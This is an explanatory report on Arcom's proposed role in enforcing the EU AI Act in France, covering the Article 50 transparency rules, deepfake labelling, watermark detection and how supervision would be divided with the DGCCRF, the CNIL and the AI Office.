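# Arcom's role in enforcing the EU AI Act in France

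## Arcom and the French plan for supervising AI

Arcom, the Autorité de régulation de la communication audiovisuelle et numérique, is France's independent regulator of broadcasting and online platforms. On 9 September 2025 the French government published a plan under which Arcom would also check whether certain AI systems, and the organisations that use them, comply with the EU's AI Act. It would mainly check compliance with the duty to tell the public when a picture, a voice or a text comes from a machine. Sixteen other French authorities would do similar checks in other areas. The plan is not yet law because it needs an act of Parliament. The newest bill to deal with the AI Act had only just reached Parliament in early December 2026, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain*.

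### The AI Act and its national supervisors

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in June 2024 as the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its first recital, in the Journal officiel de l'Union européenne, sets two aims: uniform rules for AI systems across the single market, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy. The Act takes its method from product regulation. Arcep's *Avis n° 2025-1765* (2025), the French telecoms regulator's opinion on a draft of the national bill, describes an approach that classifies AI systems by risk and sets obligations accordingly.

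Article 5 of the AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems may be sold but must meet a long list of requirements. Some are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts or medical devices (Annex I), and others serve sensitive purposes such as hiring, policing or border control (Annex III). Article 50 adds transparency duties. Roughly, people should be able to find out that they are talking to a machine or looking at something a machine made.

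Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority is a national body that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act and can order corrections when they do not. The term "market surveillance" comes from product law and does not refer to watching people. A toy manufacturer, for example, is responsible for the safety of its toys, but a public authority checks the toys on sale and can demand a fix or a withdrawal. The AI Act applies the same arrangement to AI systems.

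Each member state has to name at least one such authority because the EU's own institutions do only part of the supervision. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Member states are mainly responsible for supervising the AI systems themselves, and the European Commission gave them until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would do it. As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly, without a national law to copy it out, but direct application does not by itself give any particular French official the right to open a file or order a correction. A company in France can therefore have duties under the Act before any French authority has the power to enforce them. Arcep explained that the AI articles of the draft bill were meant to give national authorities the powers they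 needed to check systems on the French market.

France missed the deadline for designating its authorities. In May 2025, Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), a law firm's survey of the member states, reported only that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, was arguing for its own designation. The government published its proposed chart five weeks after the deadline.

### What Arcom is

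A law of 25 October 2021 created Arcom by merging the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA), which regulated radio and television, with Hadopi, which fought online piracy. The new authority opened on 1 January 2022. Viewing was moving from television sets to the internet, and the legislature wanted one regulator for both.

Arcom still does much of the work the CSA did. It authorises radio and television services, signs agreements with them, and checks that they respect pluralism, protect minors and report news honestly. Any viewer or listener can complain about a programme. A member of staff then watches or listens to the passage, writes up the facts and the relevant law, and passes the file to Arcom's board. Arcom inherited its anti-piracy work from Hadopi, and can now also act against the copies that appear after a court has ruled against a pirate service. Its work on platforms is newer.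 In May 2024 another law made Arcom France's coordinator for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, and gave smaller roles to the CNIL and the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate.

The legislature made independence central to Arcom's design because the regulator's decisions affect a basic freedom. *L'Autorité de régulation de la communication audiovisuelle et numérique*, Senator Szczurek's 2025 report for the Senate's finance committee, sets out the safeguards. Nine members make every decision collectively. The President of the Republic appoints the chair, the presidents of the two houses of Parliament choose three members each, and France's two highest courts, the Conseil d'État and the Cour de cassation, supply one judge each. Members serve a single six-year term, cannot be removed at will, and face limits on the posts they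 may take for three years after leaving. Szczurek found a possible imbalance in the current board, where seven of the nine members have a mainly public-sector background and only two have significant experience in private companies. This raises concerns about the board's knowledge of the industry more than about its independence from ministers.

Arcom's independent status matters for the AI plan because most of the bodies in it do not share that status. By a count of the government's chart, nine of the seventeen proposed authorities are directorates or officials of ministries, including the DGCCRF. There are obvious reasons to want an independent body, rather than a minister's staff, to look into AI-written political news.

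Arcom's remit has also widened repeatedly. Its *Rapport annuel 2024* counts 14 laws and ordinances that added to the remit in five years; Szczurek, who includes European legislation, counts 16 texts in recent years. On 19 November 2026, Parliament widened the remit again with a law on what online platforms owe press publishers for using their content. According to *Droits voisins* (Boero, 2026), the law will allow Arcom to demand data from the platforms, penalise them and set the payment itself. In October 2025, Szczurek listed the supervision of AI systems among Arcom's future tasks, along with checks on the transparency of political advertising. Szczurek expected the new European laws, taken together, to give Arcom a firmer role in regulating content and platforms.

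### The designation plan

The document of 9 September 2025 is a chart with 34 rows, each covering an area of the AI Act. It assigns each area to one or more of seventeen existing authorities and creates no new body. Some of the authorities are obvious choices, such as the medicines agency for medical devices, the banking supervisor for financial services, and the radio frequency agency for radio equipment. Others are less obvious, such as France's highest courts, which would supervise AI systems used in the administration of justice.

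Two directorates of the economy ministry would share the coordination. The DGE, the enterprise directorate, would coordinate strategy and represent France on the European AI Board, where the member states work together on applying the Act. The DGCCRF would coordinate the authorities' daily work and act as the single point of contact. All seventeen authorities could draw on shared technical expertise at two state bodies, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the digital regulation centre PEReN.

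Three authorities would carry most of the load. The legal analysis *EU AI Act Implementation* counts 15 areas for the CNIL, 14 for the DGCCRF and 7 for Arcom, against one to three for each of the rest. The totals hide a difference in kind, though. The CNIL would be alone in ten of its fifteen areas, among them biometrics, employment and most of the banned uses of facial and emotion recognition. The DGCCRF would have only toys entirely to itself, plus vocational training, which the chart splits off from the rest of education. Arcom's seven areas look like this:

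| Area | Part of the AI Act | Authority that would share it with Arcom |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that interact directly with people | Transparency (Article 50) | DGCCRF |
| Generation of audio, images, video or text | Transparency (Article 50) | DGCCRF |
| Deepfakes | Transparency (Article 50) | DGCCRF |
| Generation of informative text on matters of public interest | Transparency (Article 50) | None |
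| Subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques | Prohibited practices (Article 5) | DGCCRF |
| Exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation | Prohibited practices (Article 5) | DGCCRF |
| AI systems in democratic processes | High-risk systems (Annex III) | CNIL |

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The "democratic processes" row covers systems meant to influence elections or how people vote.

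Arcom's share of the supervision centres on transparency. It appears in four of the chart's five rows for Article 50; the fifth, on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, goes to the CNIL. Arcom has no part in supervising the Annex I products. The only area it would supervise alone is informative text on matters of public interest.

That last assignment is a little odd, because Arcom does not usually deal with text. It does have long experience with news and public debate, and its record on pluralism probably explains the choice. But in France the courts, not Arcom, handle offences such as insult and defamation in the written press. Szczurek reports that Roch-Olivier Maistre, who chaired Arcom until early 2025, has even proposed moving broadcasters to the same regime, so that judges would take over those cases from Arcom. Under the designation plan, the one area where Arcom is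 the sole authority could extend its role to newspapers and news sites.

### Why existing regulators, and what critics object to

The government's explanation is that the DGE wanted supervision to lie with the "administrations, agencies and authorities with sectoral competence or relevance", in the translation given by Bossi Malafosse (2025), in *AI Regulation*. Under this principle, for example, the authority that already knows the banks should supervise their AI. The appeal for companies is that most of them would deal with the regulator they already have, as *EU AI Act Implementation* points out. The same analysis also makes a practical case for pooling technical experts, since AI specialists may be scarce and budgets tight, and a common pool would spare each authority from recruiting its own.

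Giving an authority AI work that closely matches its existing work makes sense, and radio equipment is the clearest case. The radio frequency agency and the anti-fraud officers already check whether such equipment meets the rules for sale, and the draft bill would have them also check the AI inside it. Arcep found the extension of the officers' powers coherent and thought the agency's new task would complement its existing ones.

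Arcom's existing work is less closely related to its role under the AI Act. It knows deceptive content, and through the DSA it knows the platforms on which deepfakes spread. But the AI Act also places duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider of an image generator need not be a broadcaster or a platform, so Arcom may never have dealt with it. When a viewer complains, Arcom considers whether a particular programme broke the rules, whereas a market surveillance authority has to consider whether a system meets its legal requirements across all its output.

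The most common criticism of the plan is that it is complicated. *EU AI Act Implementation* calls the scheme complex because of the number of authorities and the many areas they share, and notes that the DGCCRF and Arcom would almost never act alone. *French Governance of the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), a client briefing by the international law firm Goodwin, lists fragmentation as the first risk. Several authorities might interpret the same rule differently, and a company active in several sectors would have to deal with all of them. Goodwin also expects delays while each authority learns about AI, but considers the authorities' knowledge of their own industries the plan's main strength.

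Suppose a company sells a talking doll with an AI character. The DGCCRF, the company's usual regulator, would supervise any AI that plays a part in the doll's safety. The DGCCRF and Arcom would enforce the duty to make clear that the child is talking to a machine and the ban on exploiting a child's vulnerability. If the doll reads emotions from the child's voice, the CNIL would enforce the transparency duty for that. The company would then keep its usual regulator and gain two more, one of which it may well never have dealt with.

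All of this is prediction, as nobody has yet run the scheme. A single AI regulator would still have to settle boundaries with the CNIL over personal data and with the medicines agency over medical devices. The EU legislature has also recognised the problem. Under a recital in the Council of the EU's published text of the AI omnibus, the July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, the Commission and the national authorities should make sure that supervision does not lead to overlaps.

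The more fundamental objection predates the plan. In March 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, two senior state engineers examined French digital regulation for the economy ministry. In *Gouvernance et coordination des instances nationales de régulation du numérique*, de Mercey and Ravier (2023) wrote that fragmentation was partly unavoidable because digital technology had spread into everything. But they also found that France gives the new powers created by each European law to existing bodies, either because the subject seems close to a body's current work or because that body has a stronger negotiating position. They concluded that this model was reaching its limits and that France needed to rethink the organisation of digital regulation as a whole. Two and a half years later, the designation plan again divided the new powers among existing bodies.

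## What the transparency rules require

Four of the seven areas that the designation plan gives Arcom come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which divides the duty to inform the public between providers and deployers. Providers, such as the maker of an image generator, must build transparency into the AI system itself. Deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, must tell their audience about particular pieces of content. An advertising agency that uses an image generator to put a film star into a commercial is a deployer. A company that builds its own generator and uses it has both sets of duties.

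The provider's system marks its output with a machine-readable signal, such as an invisible watermark. The deployer adds the label, which is a notice that people can see or hear. If an image has a mark but no label, most people looking at it won't know that it came from an AI system.

Arcom's work would come from Articles 50(1), 50(2) and 50(4), since the plan leaves Article 50(3), on emotion recognition, to the CNIL.

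### Dates, guidelines and code of practice

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one exception. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI omnibus published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, gave some providers more time to mark AI-generated content. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, as the law firm Steptoe explains. That period is now over, and it never covered the other duties. From August, a chatbot that also makes pictures had to tell people it was an AI, even if its pictures went unmarked until December.

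Article 50 is short and leaves a lot open. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets each duty, with dozens of examples. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. It has since adopted them, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers them in French and nearly all the other official languages. The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company that disagrees with the Commission can argue its own interpretation in court.

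The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the marking and labelling duties into steps that a company can follow. The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 10 June 2026). According to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission found on 8 July that the code adequately covers the duties, and the European AI Board endorsed that finding the next day.

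Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the Act, but it changes how authorities treat the company. The European Commission expects authorities to focus on whether signatories have kept to the code. Companies that have not signed should expect more requests for information, and should compare their own measures with the code's and explain any gaps.

The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the part on marking. Its examples for the part on labelling include Bulgari, Getty Images, Iberdrola and Lufthansa. None of the examples is a broadcaster or a newspaper, although the full list is longer.

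### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. The duty covers chatbots, voice assistants, companion robots and AI agents that write emails or make bookings for someone. The European Commission considers that an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for.

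The provider can choose the form of the notice, but a sentence in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". One clear notice at the start will usually do, though AI companions and systems that give health or financial advice will probably have to repeat it. A system that may talk to children needs a notice that children can understand.

The duty does not arise when the public deals with a person who is using AI, such as a call-centre employee who uses an AI tool to help answer a customer. It also does not apply where the AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard taken from consumer law. The Commission reads this exception narrowly and wants almost no doubt that such a person would recognise the AI. The exception covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk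 chatbot or a lifelike robot pet. If children or elderly people may use a system and would find it less obvious that it is AI, the provider cannot rely on the exception. This is much stricter than a test based on an average person would suggest, and a provider might well contest it.

Another exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime, but not tools the public uses to report crimes. The marking and labelling rules have similar law-enforcement exceptions.

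### Marking by the provider

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Providers must also make a detector available, because a mark that nobody can read does not satisfy the duty. Together, the marks and detectors must be effective, reliable, robust (able to survive editing and attack) and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems). These requirements apply as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art.

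Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, or output that does not substantially alter what the user put in. The European Commission treats spelling correction, text translation, noise reduction and red-eye removal as exempt. Summaries, face replacement and realistic speech in a particular person's voice must be marked. The Commission also excludes source code and some purely technical material that never leaves a company.

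For most files, Bontcheva and colleagues require two layers of marking. One is digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to the file. The other is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, for example in the pixels or the sound. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model handles; 200 of them make roughly 150 English words.)

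The Commission excludes only very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, from the marking duty. A 100-word AI-written post about an election therefore falls under Article 50(2), but the code does not require companies to watermark text shorter than 150 words, presumably because nobody can yet do so reliably. Much political content online is below that threshold.

The transparency rules also apply to open-source systems, but the code is less strict about them. Their providers need only advise users against deliberately removing metadata marks, while other signatories must prohibit it.

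### Labelling deepfakes

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or manipulated image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be ...". The definition does not cover text, even when it is misleading.

The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to cover anything that exists or plausibly could, so a realistic picture of a person who never lived can count as a deepfake. This fits the purpose of the rule, since an invented eyewitness can mislead people as much as a fake minister can. But it stretches the word "existing" and may be the reading most open to challenge in court. "Entities" means animals and other living things. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because nobody would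 think it was real.

Whether content is a deepfake depends on how it would appear to the audience the deployer could reasonably foresee, including children and people who know little about AI, and not on the deployer's intentions. Content that would fool only those groups may still be a deepfake. Context can also take content outside the definition, as with special effects in films, which audiences expect. Minor changes, such as correcting colour or removing a passer-by, usually do not make a deepfake, although the same change to a news photograph might.

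A label must be clear and distinguishable, and the audience must receive it no later than their first exposure to the content. The code's standard label is an icon with the letters "AI", which may appear, for instance, in the top right corner. A video should show it at the beginning, again after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio-only content needs a short spoken notice. Bontcheva and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office designed free icons after user tests in several member states, and that versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear in those tests.

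The duty is lighter if the deepfake belongs to an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The code allows a notice beside the video, on an exhibition leaflet or in the credits. It mentions end credits, which are hard to reconcile with the rule that people must be told by the time they first see or hear the deepfake.

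### Labelling text on matters of public interest

Article 50(4) also covers text that AI has generated or manipulated, if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The plan would give this area to Arcom alone. The European Commission's examples include a listed company's report to investors, a weather institute's storm warning and an article on a lifestyle website about diets and disease. The duty does not cover a novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user.

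No label is necessary if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The review must address the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar does not count, and neither does a review by a second AI. The exception lapses if someone uses AI to rewrite the text substantially after the editor has approved it.

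The Act and the code do not quite match here. Under the Act, a publisher is exempt from labelling a text only if it both reviews the text and takes responsibility for it. Bontcheva and colleagues define the text that needs a label as text with neither review nor responsibility. If a newspaper takes responsibility for its AI summaries but nobody checks them, the summaries would not need a label on a literal reading of the code. They would need one under the Act, which prevails.

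### Four cases

If a production company makes a historical documentary that uses a clone of a dead general's voice to read the general's letters, the provider of the voice tool must mark the audio and the production company must disclose the clone. The recording is a deepfake because it falsely appears authentic, even if the letters are genuine. It is less certain how prominent the disclosure must be. The company could argue that its film is a creative work and claim the lighter duty. The European Commission accepts that some documentaries qualify, but it wants works that are both informative and creative to be treated as informative and carry a full label. For most documentaries, that probably means a notice at the start and after each advertising break, both on screen and in sound.

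Dubbing is harder to classify. If a programme dubs a living interviewee into French using a clone of their voice, the meaning is still the interviewee's own, and viewers know that programmes use dubbing. But they may still believe that the interviewee speaks French.

The channel that shows the documentary may have no duties under Article 50, because a broadcaster that only transmits other people's content is not a deployer. If the channel commissioned the film, its status seems to depend on whether it had control over the use of AI. Arcom could therefore find that the duty lies with a producer it has never dealt with rather than the channel it already regulates.

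A satirical video in which a politician appears to announce a tax on sunshine is probably a deepfake if it looks real, and the lighter duty applies as long as the satire is evident. But the more evident the joke, the less the video "would falsely appear" authentic, until it may no longer be a deepfake at all. The lighter duty therefore covers videos whose satire is plain to most viewers but would still fool some. Deadpan satire that many viewers miss is not evident and needs the full label. The same clip might qualify for the lighter duty on a comedy show's own channel but not in a feed of news videos. The Commission does not expect deployers to answer for reposts that they could not reasonably foresee.

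A newspaper does not have to label an AI-drafted news article if an editor has properly checked it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it. The provider of the drafting tool must still mark the text. It is unclear how much checking is enough, particularly when an editor approves fifty articles in a day. The Commission rules out "cursory editorial approval" but cannot define in advance what counts as cursory. The exception covers only text, so if the article includes a realistic AI picture of the event, the newspaper must label the picture regardless of who has reviewed it.

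A private person who posts a deepfake on social media usually has no duty to label it, since the Act exempts people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The provider of the tool must still mark the output. The exemption leaves a large gap in the labelling duty, because a fake video of an election candidate can reach a million people without a label and without anyone breaching Article 50(4). Other laws may still apply to the video, and the DSA has its own rules for the largest platforms.

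It is not always clear who counts as a private person. Someone who regularly earns money from their posts is acting professionally, as is someone who posts for a company or another professional deployer. The Commission adds that the activity must be personal as well as non-professional. An unpaid activist who posts deepfakes for a cause, but not for any organisation, is clearly not a professional, but it is debatable whether a political campaign is "purely personal".

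### How an authority could prove a breach

To enforce any of these duties on a piece of content, an authority has to show that AI made it. In June 2026, Bontcheva and colleagues judged that in most cases no single marking technique could meet all the Act's requirements. They added that a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens may be less reliable than one in a very long text. A signatory may restrict its text detector to verified experts, including market surveillance authorities, because the results could mislead the public.

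The code says marks should survive edits such as compression, cropping, screenshots, changes of pitch and filming a screen with a camera. Marks in text should also survive paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. Companies must also test against deliberate attempts to remove or forge a mark. But the code gives no survival rates and sets no maximum error rate. A signatory has to demonstrate "low error rates", and it may use its own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Two companies could therefore both report low error rates after measuring different things, which would leave an authority with little basis for comparing them.

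A forensic detector looks for traces that AI generation leaves in the content, so it doesn't need a mark. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider such detectors mature enough to meet the Act's standard, and made them optional. This weakness matters most when someone sets out to deceive the public, because that person has good reason to remove the mark or use a tool that never added one.

Each provider may also have its own watermark and detector, so an authority with an unlabelled clip may have to try several detectors. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together to a minimum degree. Google, which has its own watermark, SynthID, already works with other AI developers to promote trust across platforms. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among them.

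When a detector finds a mark, the code makes the result usable as evidence. The authority can download a digitally signed record with the time, the detector's identity and a hash, a short string computed from the file that shows which file the detector examined. Market surveillance authorities get free and unlimited access. They should keep their own copy of any file they upload, since the provider has to delete it.

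Even a reliable positive result shows only that AI generated or altered the content, not that anyone had to label it. The text may have had a proper editor, or the video may come from a private person. A negative result shows even less. The content may be human work, someone may have removed the mark, or an older system may have produced it between August and December 2026, when the provider did not yet have to mark anything.

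The provider's duty is easier to check than the deployer's. An authority can generate a hundred images with a system, crop and compress them, and see how many the provider's detector still recognises. Signatories must also provide their compliance documents and access to their marking tools if an authority makes a reasoned request. With a deployer, the authority starts from a single piece of content that may have lost its marks, and may need the deployer's files to show that AI was involved. For a news article, even the files may be inconclusive, because the code does not require publishers to document the review of individual texts.

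## How Arcom would share the work with other authorities

Arcom would share six of its seven areas with another authority, five with the DGCCRF and one with the CNIL. In their chart, the DGCCRF and DGE (2025) do not explain how the authorities would divide the work in each shared area.

The two directorates divided the work between authorities in other areas. In the justice system, for example, France's highest courts would supervise the AI systems that judicial authorities use, and the CNIL would supervise the rest. Arcom's rows contain no such division. Either the directorates wanted both authorities to cover the whole of each area, or they left the question for later.

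The simplest way to divide the work would be by type of operator. Arcom would supervise broadcasters, platforms and publishers, and the DGCCRF would supervise everyone else. Companies would know which authority to contact, but most AI developers would fall under the DGCCRF, so Arcom would have little to do with chatbots or image generators.

The authorities could also divide the work by content, with Arcom handling news and politics and the DGCCRF handling advertising and sales. That is easy enough for a single video, but much harder for a system that can produce all these kinds of content.

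The DGCCRF and Arcom could instead divide cases by the kind of harm. The DGCCRF would act when people might lose money or buy something they didn't want, and Arcom would act when the public might be misled about public affairs. This fits their existing missions best, although it may take an investigation to find out what the harm is.

The chart follows none of these dividing lines. It makes Arcom alone responsible for text on matters of public interest, which suggests the last one, but it assigns deepfakes to both authorities, even though a deepfake can misinform the public just as well as a text can. Parliament could still write a dividing line into the new bill, or the authorities could agree on one themselves.

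Some overlap is probably unavoidable. Marty's *Application des DMA et DSA en France* distinguishes regulators with horizontal jurisdiction, such as the competition authority, from those with vertical jurisdiction, such as Arcom and the CNIL. The DGCCRF is closer to the horizontal kind, since it protects consumers in every industry. The DGCCRF and Arcom both already have jurisdiction over television channels that sell subscriptions.

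### The DGCCRF

The division of responsibility is clearest for deepfakes. The DGCCRF is the obvious authority for a deepfake of a film star recommending an investment, and Arcom for one of a minister announcing a curfew. Both authorities could have an interest in a deepfake of a minister recommending an investment.

A shop's sales chatbot belongs with the DGCCRF, while a chatbot that answers questions about election candidates is closer to Arcom's work. AI companions are harder to place. A teenager who pays for one every month is a consumer, but also a minor, and Arcom has long experience of protecting minors from harmful programmes.

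None of these dividing lines helps much in deciding which authority should enforce the marking duty. The same image generator can produce a shoe advertisement and a picture of a fake riot, and its provider must mark both. The provider may be neither a shop nor a broadcaster. It also breaches the duty as soon as its system leaves an image unmarked, before anyone has been misled, so there may be no harm to indicate which authority should act. The two authorities would have to agree on who opens the case.

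The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities are different because they apply only if a system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority therefore has to identify the harm anyway. Pressure to buy would point to the DGCCRF, which already deals with unfair commercial practices, and pressure on how people vote would point to Arcom.

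If Arcom and the DGCCRF disagreed, the DGCCRF would have some advantages. It would coordinate the authorities' daily work and represent them in the European AI Board's subgroup for market surveillance. This role would not necessarily let it overrule the other authorities, and the chart shows no such power. Still, the DGCCRF, a ministry directorate, would be coordinating Arcom, an independent authority, including in cases about political deepfakes.

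### The CNIL

Arcom and the CNIL would share responsibility for AI systems meant to influence elections or voting, but not for tools whose output voters never see, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. Whether a system is covered depends on the purpose its provider intends, so a general image generator does not become high-risk just because someone uses it to make a fake picture of a candidate.

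The natural division would be for the CNIL to examine how a system uses data about voters and for Arcom to examine the messages voters receive. Similarly, according to the Sénat, Article 35 of the government's November 2025 bill adapting French law to EU law would designate both authorities for the EU regulation on political advertising, which covers transparency and the targeting of voters.

This division would work less well for a system that profiles each voter and then writes them a personal message. A misleading message may result directly from the profile, and the provider has one set of technical documents for the whole system, so both authorities would need to read the same documents.

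The authorities have some time to work this out. The EU's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026), the French text of the AI omnibus, postpones the requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, after the French presidential election that spring.

### The European Commission's AI Office

The division of work with the AI Office is much clearer, and it removes more from Arcom's remit. The original Article 75 of the AI Act let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The EU has since amended Article 75 to make the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems, and to extend the rule to cases where two companies in the same group developed the model and the system.

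The AI Office also becomes the only supervisor of AI systems that are, or are embedded in, a very large online platform or search engine. Under the DSA, these are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. The AI Office supervises embedded systems regardless of who built the model.

The rule for systems built on a provider's own model has exceptions, including AI linked to the products in Annex I, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Elections are not an exception, although they appear in the same point of Annex III as the administration of justice. If a company built a voter-persuasion system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office, not Arcom and the CNIL, would supervise the company.

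All this applies to providers. A deployer comes under the AI Office only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. A newspaper or advertising agency that uses someone else's system stays under national supervision, whatever model the system uses.

The effect on Arcom is therefore very uneven. It loses supervision of the best-known providers for chatbots and marking. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer assistants built on their own models, and so does Mistral, a French company that one might expect a French authority to supervise. These four companies probably account for most chatbot conversations in France.

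Arcom and the DGCCRF would still supervise providers that build on other companies' models, such as a start-up that adapts an open model to clone voices or a retailer that puts its own name on a chatbot. There may be a great many of these providers, most of them small. Arcom would lose very little responsibility for deepfakes and public-interest text, because the labelling duties fall on deployers.

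The chart is ten months older than the omnibus, so it reflects none of this. The AI Office would supervise the industry's largest companies, although the chart's row on generated content appears to describe a mandate over the whole industry.

Arcom could still ask the AI Office to look into a case. It would have to identify the company, describe the facts and give sound reasons for suspecting a breach. The request would go through the DGCCRF, France's single point of contact. The AI Office must take the utmost account of the request, but it has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why, so an election campaign could easily be over before it replies.

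The AI Office can ask national authorities to carry out inspections on its behalf, and must notify them before it takes a system off their national market.

### The Digital Services Act

Arcom already deals with deepfakes under the DSA, independently of the new bill. The AI Act covers providers and deployers, while the DSA covers the platforms that carry the content, whoever made it. A private person's deepfake usually needs no label under the AI Act, but it can still be a platform's responsibility under the DSA.

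As national coordinator, Arcom supervises platforms established in France, except for the duties that belong to the DGCCRF and the CNIL. The Commission leads on the very large platforms, which must assess the risks their services pose to society, including to elections, and take measures to reduce them. One possible measure listed in Article 35 of the DSA is marking deepfakes with a notice that users can see, which the AI Act would treat as labelling. A platform may choose other measures if they deal with the risk, so Article 35 does not give Arcom a simple way to have a particular video labelled.

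Both the DSA and the AI Act apply when a very large platform offers its own AI system, such as an image generator inside a social network. Under the omnibus, examination of the system starts with the platform's risk assessment, risk measures and audits under the DSA. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The European Commission handles the case under either law.

One recital of the omnibus states that authorities should use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company consents. This would limit how far Arcom could use its knowledge of platforms in an AI Act case, and that knowledge is one of the better reasons for giving it AI work. However, the recital mainly concerns the very large platforms, where Arcom would have few such cases.

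### The 2024 cooperation agreement

Arcom, the CNIL and the DGCCRF already have an agreement on how to work together. They signed Arcom's *Convention encadrant la coopération pour la mise en œuvre du règlement* (2024) on 27 June 2024, five weeks after the law that gave them their DSA roles.

Under the agreement, each authority passes on any facts it comes across that concern another. Arcom forwards each complaint to whichever authority is responsible, and the other two send Arcom a copy of any complaint that reaches them directly. The person who complained is told where the complaint has gone. When one authority opens an investigation, the others can join with its consent, and their staff can take part in the checks. Technical staff meet at least every three months, and the authorities hold a strategic meeting at least once a year.

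Arcom coordinates this work but has no power over the other two authorities. It votes for France on the European Board for Digital Services, and the other two can attend when the Board discusses their subjects.

The authorities could copy nearly all of these arrangements for the AI Act. A shared route for complaints would be especially useful, since few people who see a deepfake will know whether Arcom or the DGCCRF handles it.

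The law had already divided the work article by article, so the 2024 agreement did not have to. The DGCCRF checks, for instance, whether online marketplaces can trace their traders, and the CNIL enforces the ban on using profiles to target advertising at minors. Arcom enforces the rest. Under the AI plan, however, Arcom and the DGCCRF would enforce the same paragraphs of Article 50, often against the same companies. The 2024 agreement calls for the parties to avoid parallel action on complaints, but it has no procedure for deciding who takes a case when both authorities want it or neither does.

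Arcom coordinates the work of three authorities under the DSA, whereas the DGCCRF would coordinate seventeen under the AI Act. The agreement also rests on a French law that allows the three authorities to exchange information for their DSA work. An equivalent agreement for the AI Act would probably need a similar provision.

### A campaign deepfake

Suppose the designation plan has become law. Shortly before a presidential election, a communications firm working for one candidate uses an American image generator to make a realistic video of a rival collapsing at a rally. A French news channel broadcasts it without a label. Viewers then share the clip on a very large platform.

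| Who | Duty | Authority | Does it need the new French law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American provider | Marking the video (AI Act) | AI Office if the provider's group also built the underlying general-purpose model; otherwise Arcom and the DGCCRF | Only for Arcom and the DGCCRF |
| The communications firm | Labelling the deepfake (AI Act) | Arcom and the DGCCRF | Yes |
| The news channel | Honest reporting and pluralism (French broadcasting law) | Arcom | No |
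| The platform | Reducing risks to elections (DSA) | European Commission, with help from Arcom | No |

Being in America does not exempt the provider from the AI Act. The lawyer Alexandra Jouclard explains in an interview, JSS's *AI Act* (2026), that some duties apply wherever the provider is located if the system concerns users in the EU. Getting a distant company to answer letters can still be difficult, particularly if it has no office in Europe.

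Arcom should take the lead against the communications firm, since the video misleads voters and sells nothing. The chart does not guarantee this.

Arcom's strongest case would be against the channel, under a 1986 law. A channel that only transmits the video has no labelling duty under the AI Act, but it still has to report honestly. If the channel's own staff had generated the video, the channel would also be a deployer, and Arcom and the DGCCRF could both act under the AI Act.

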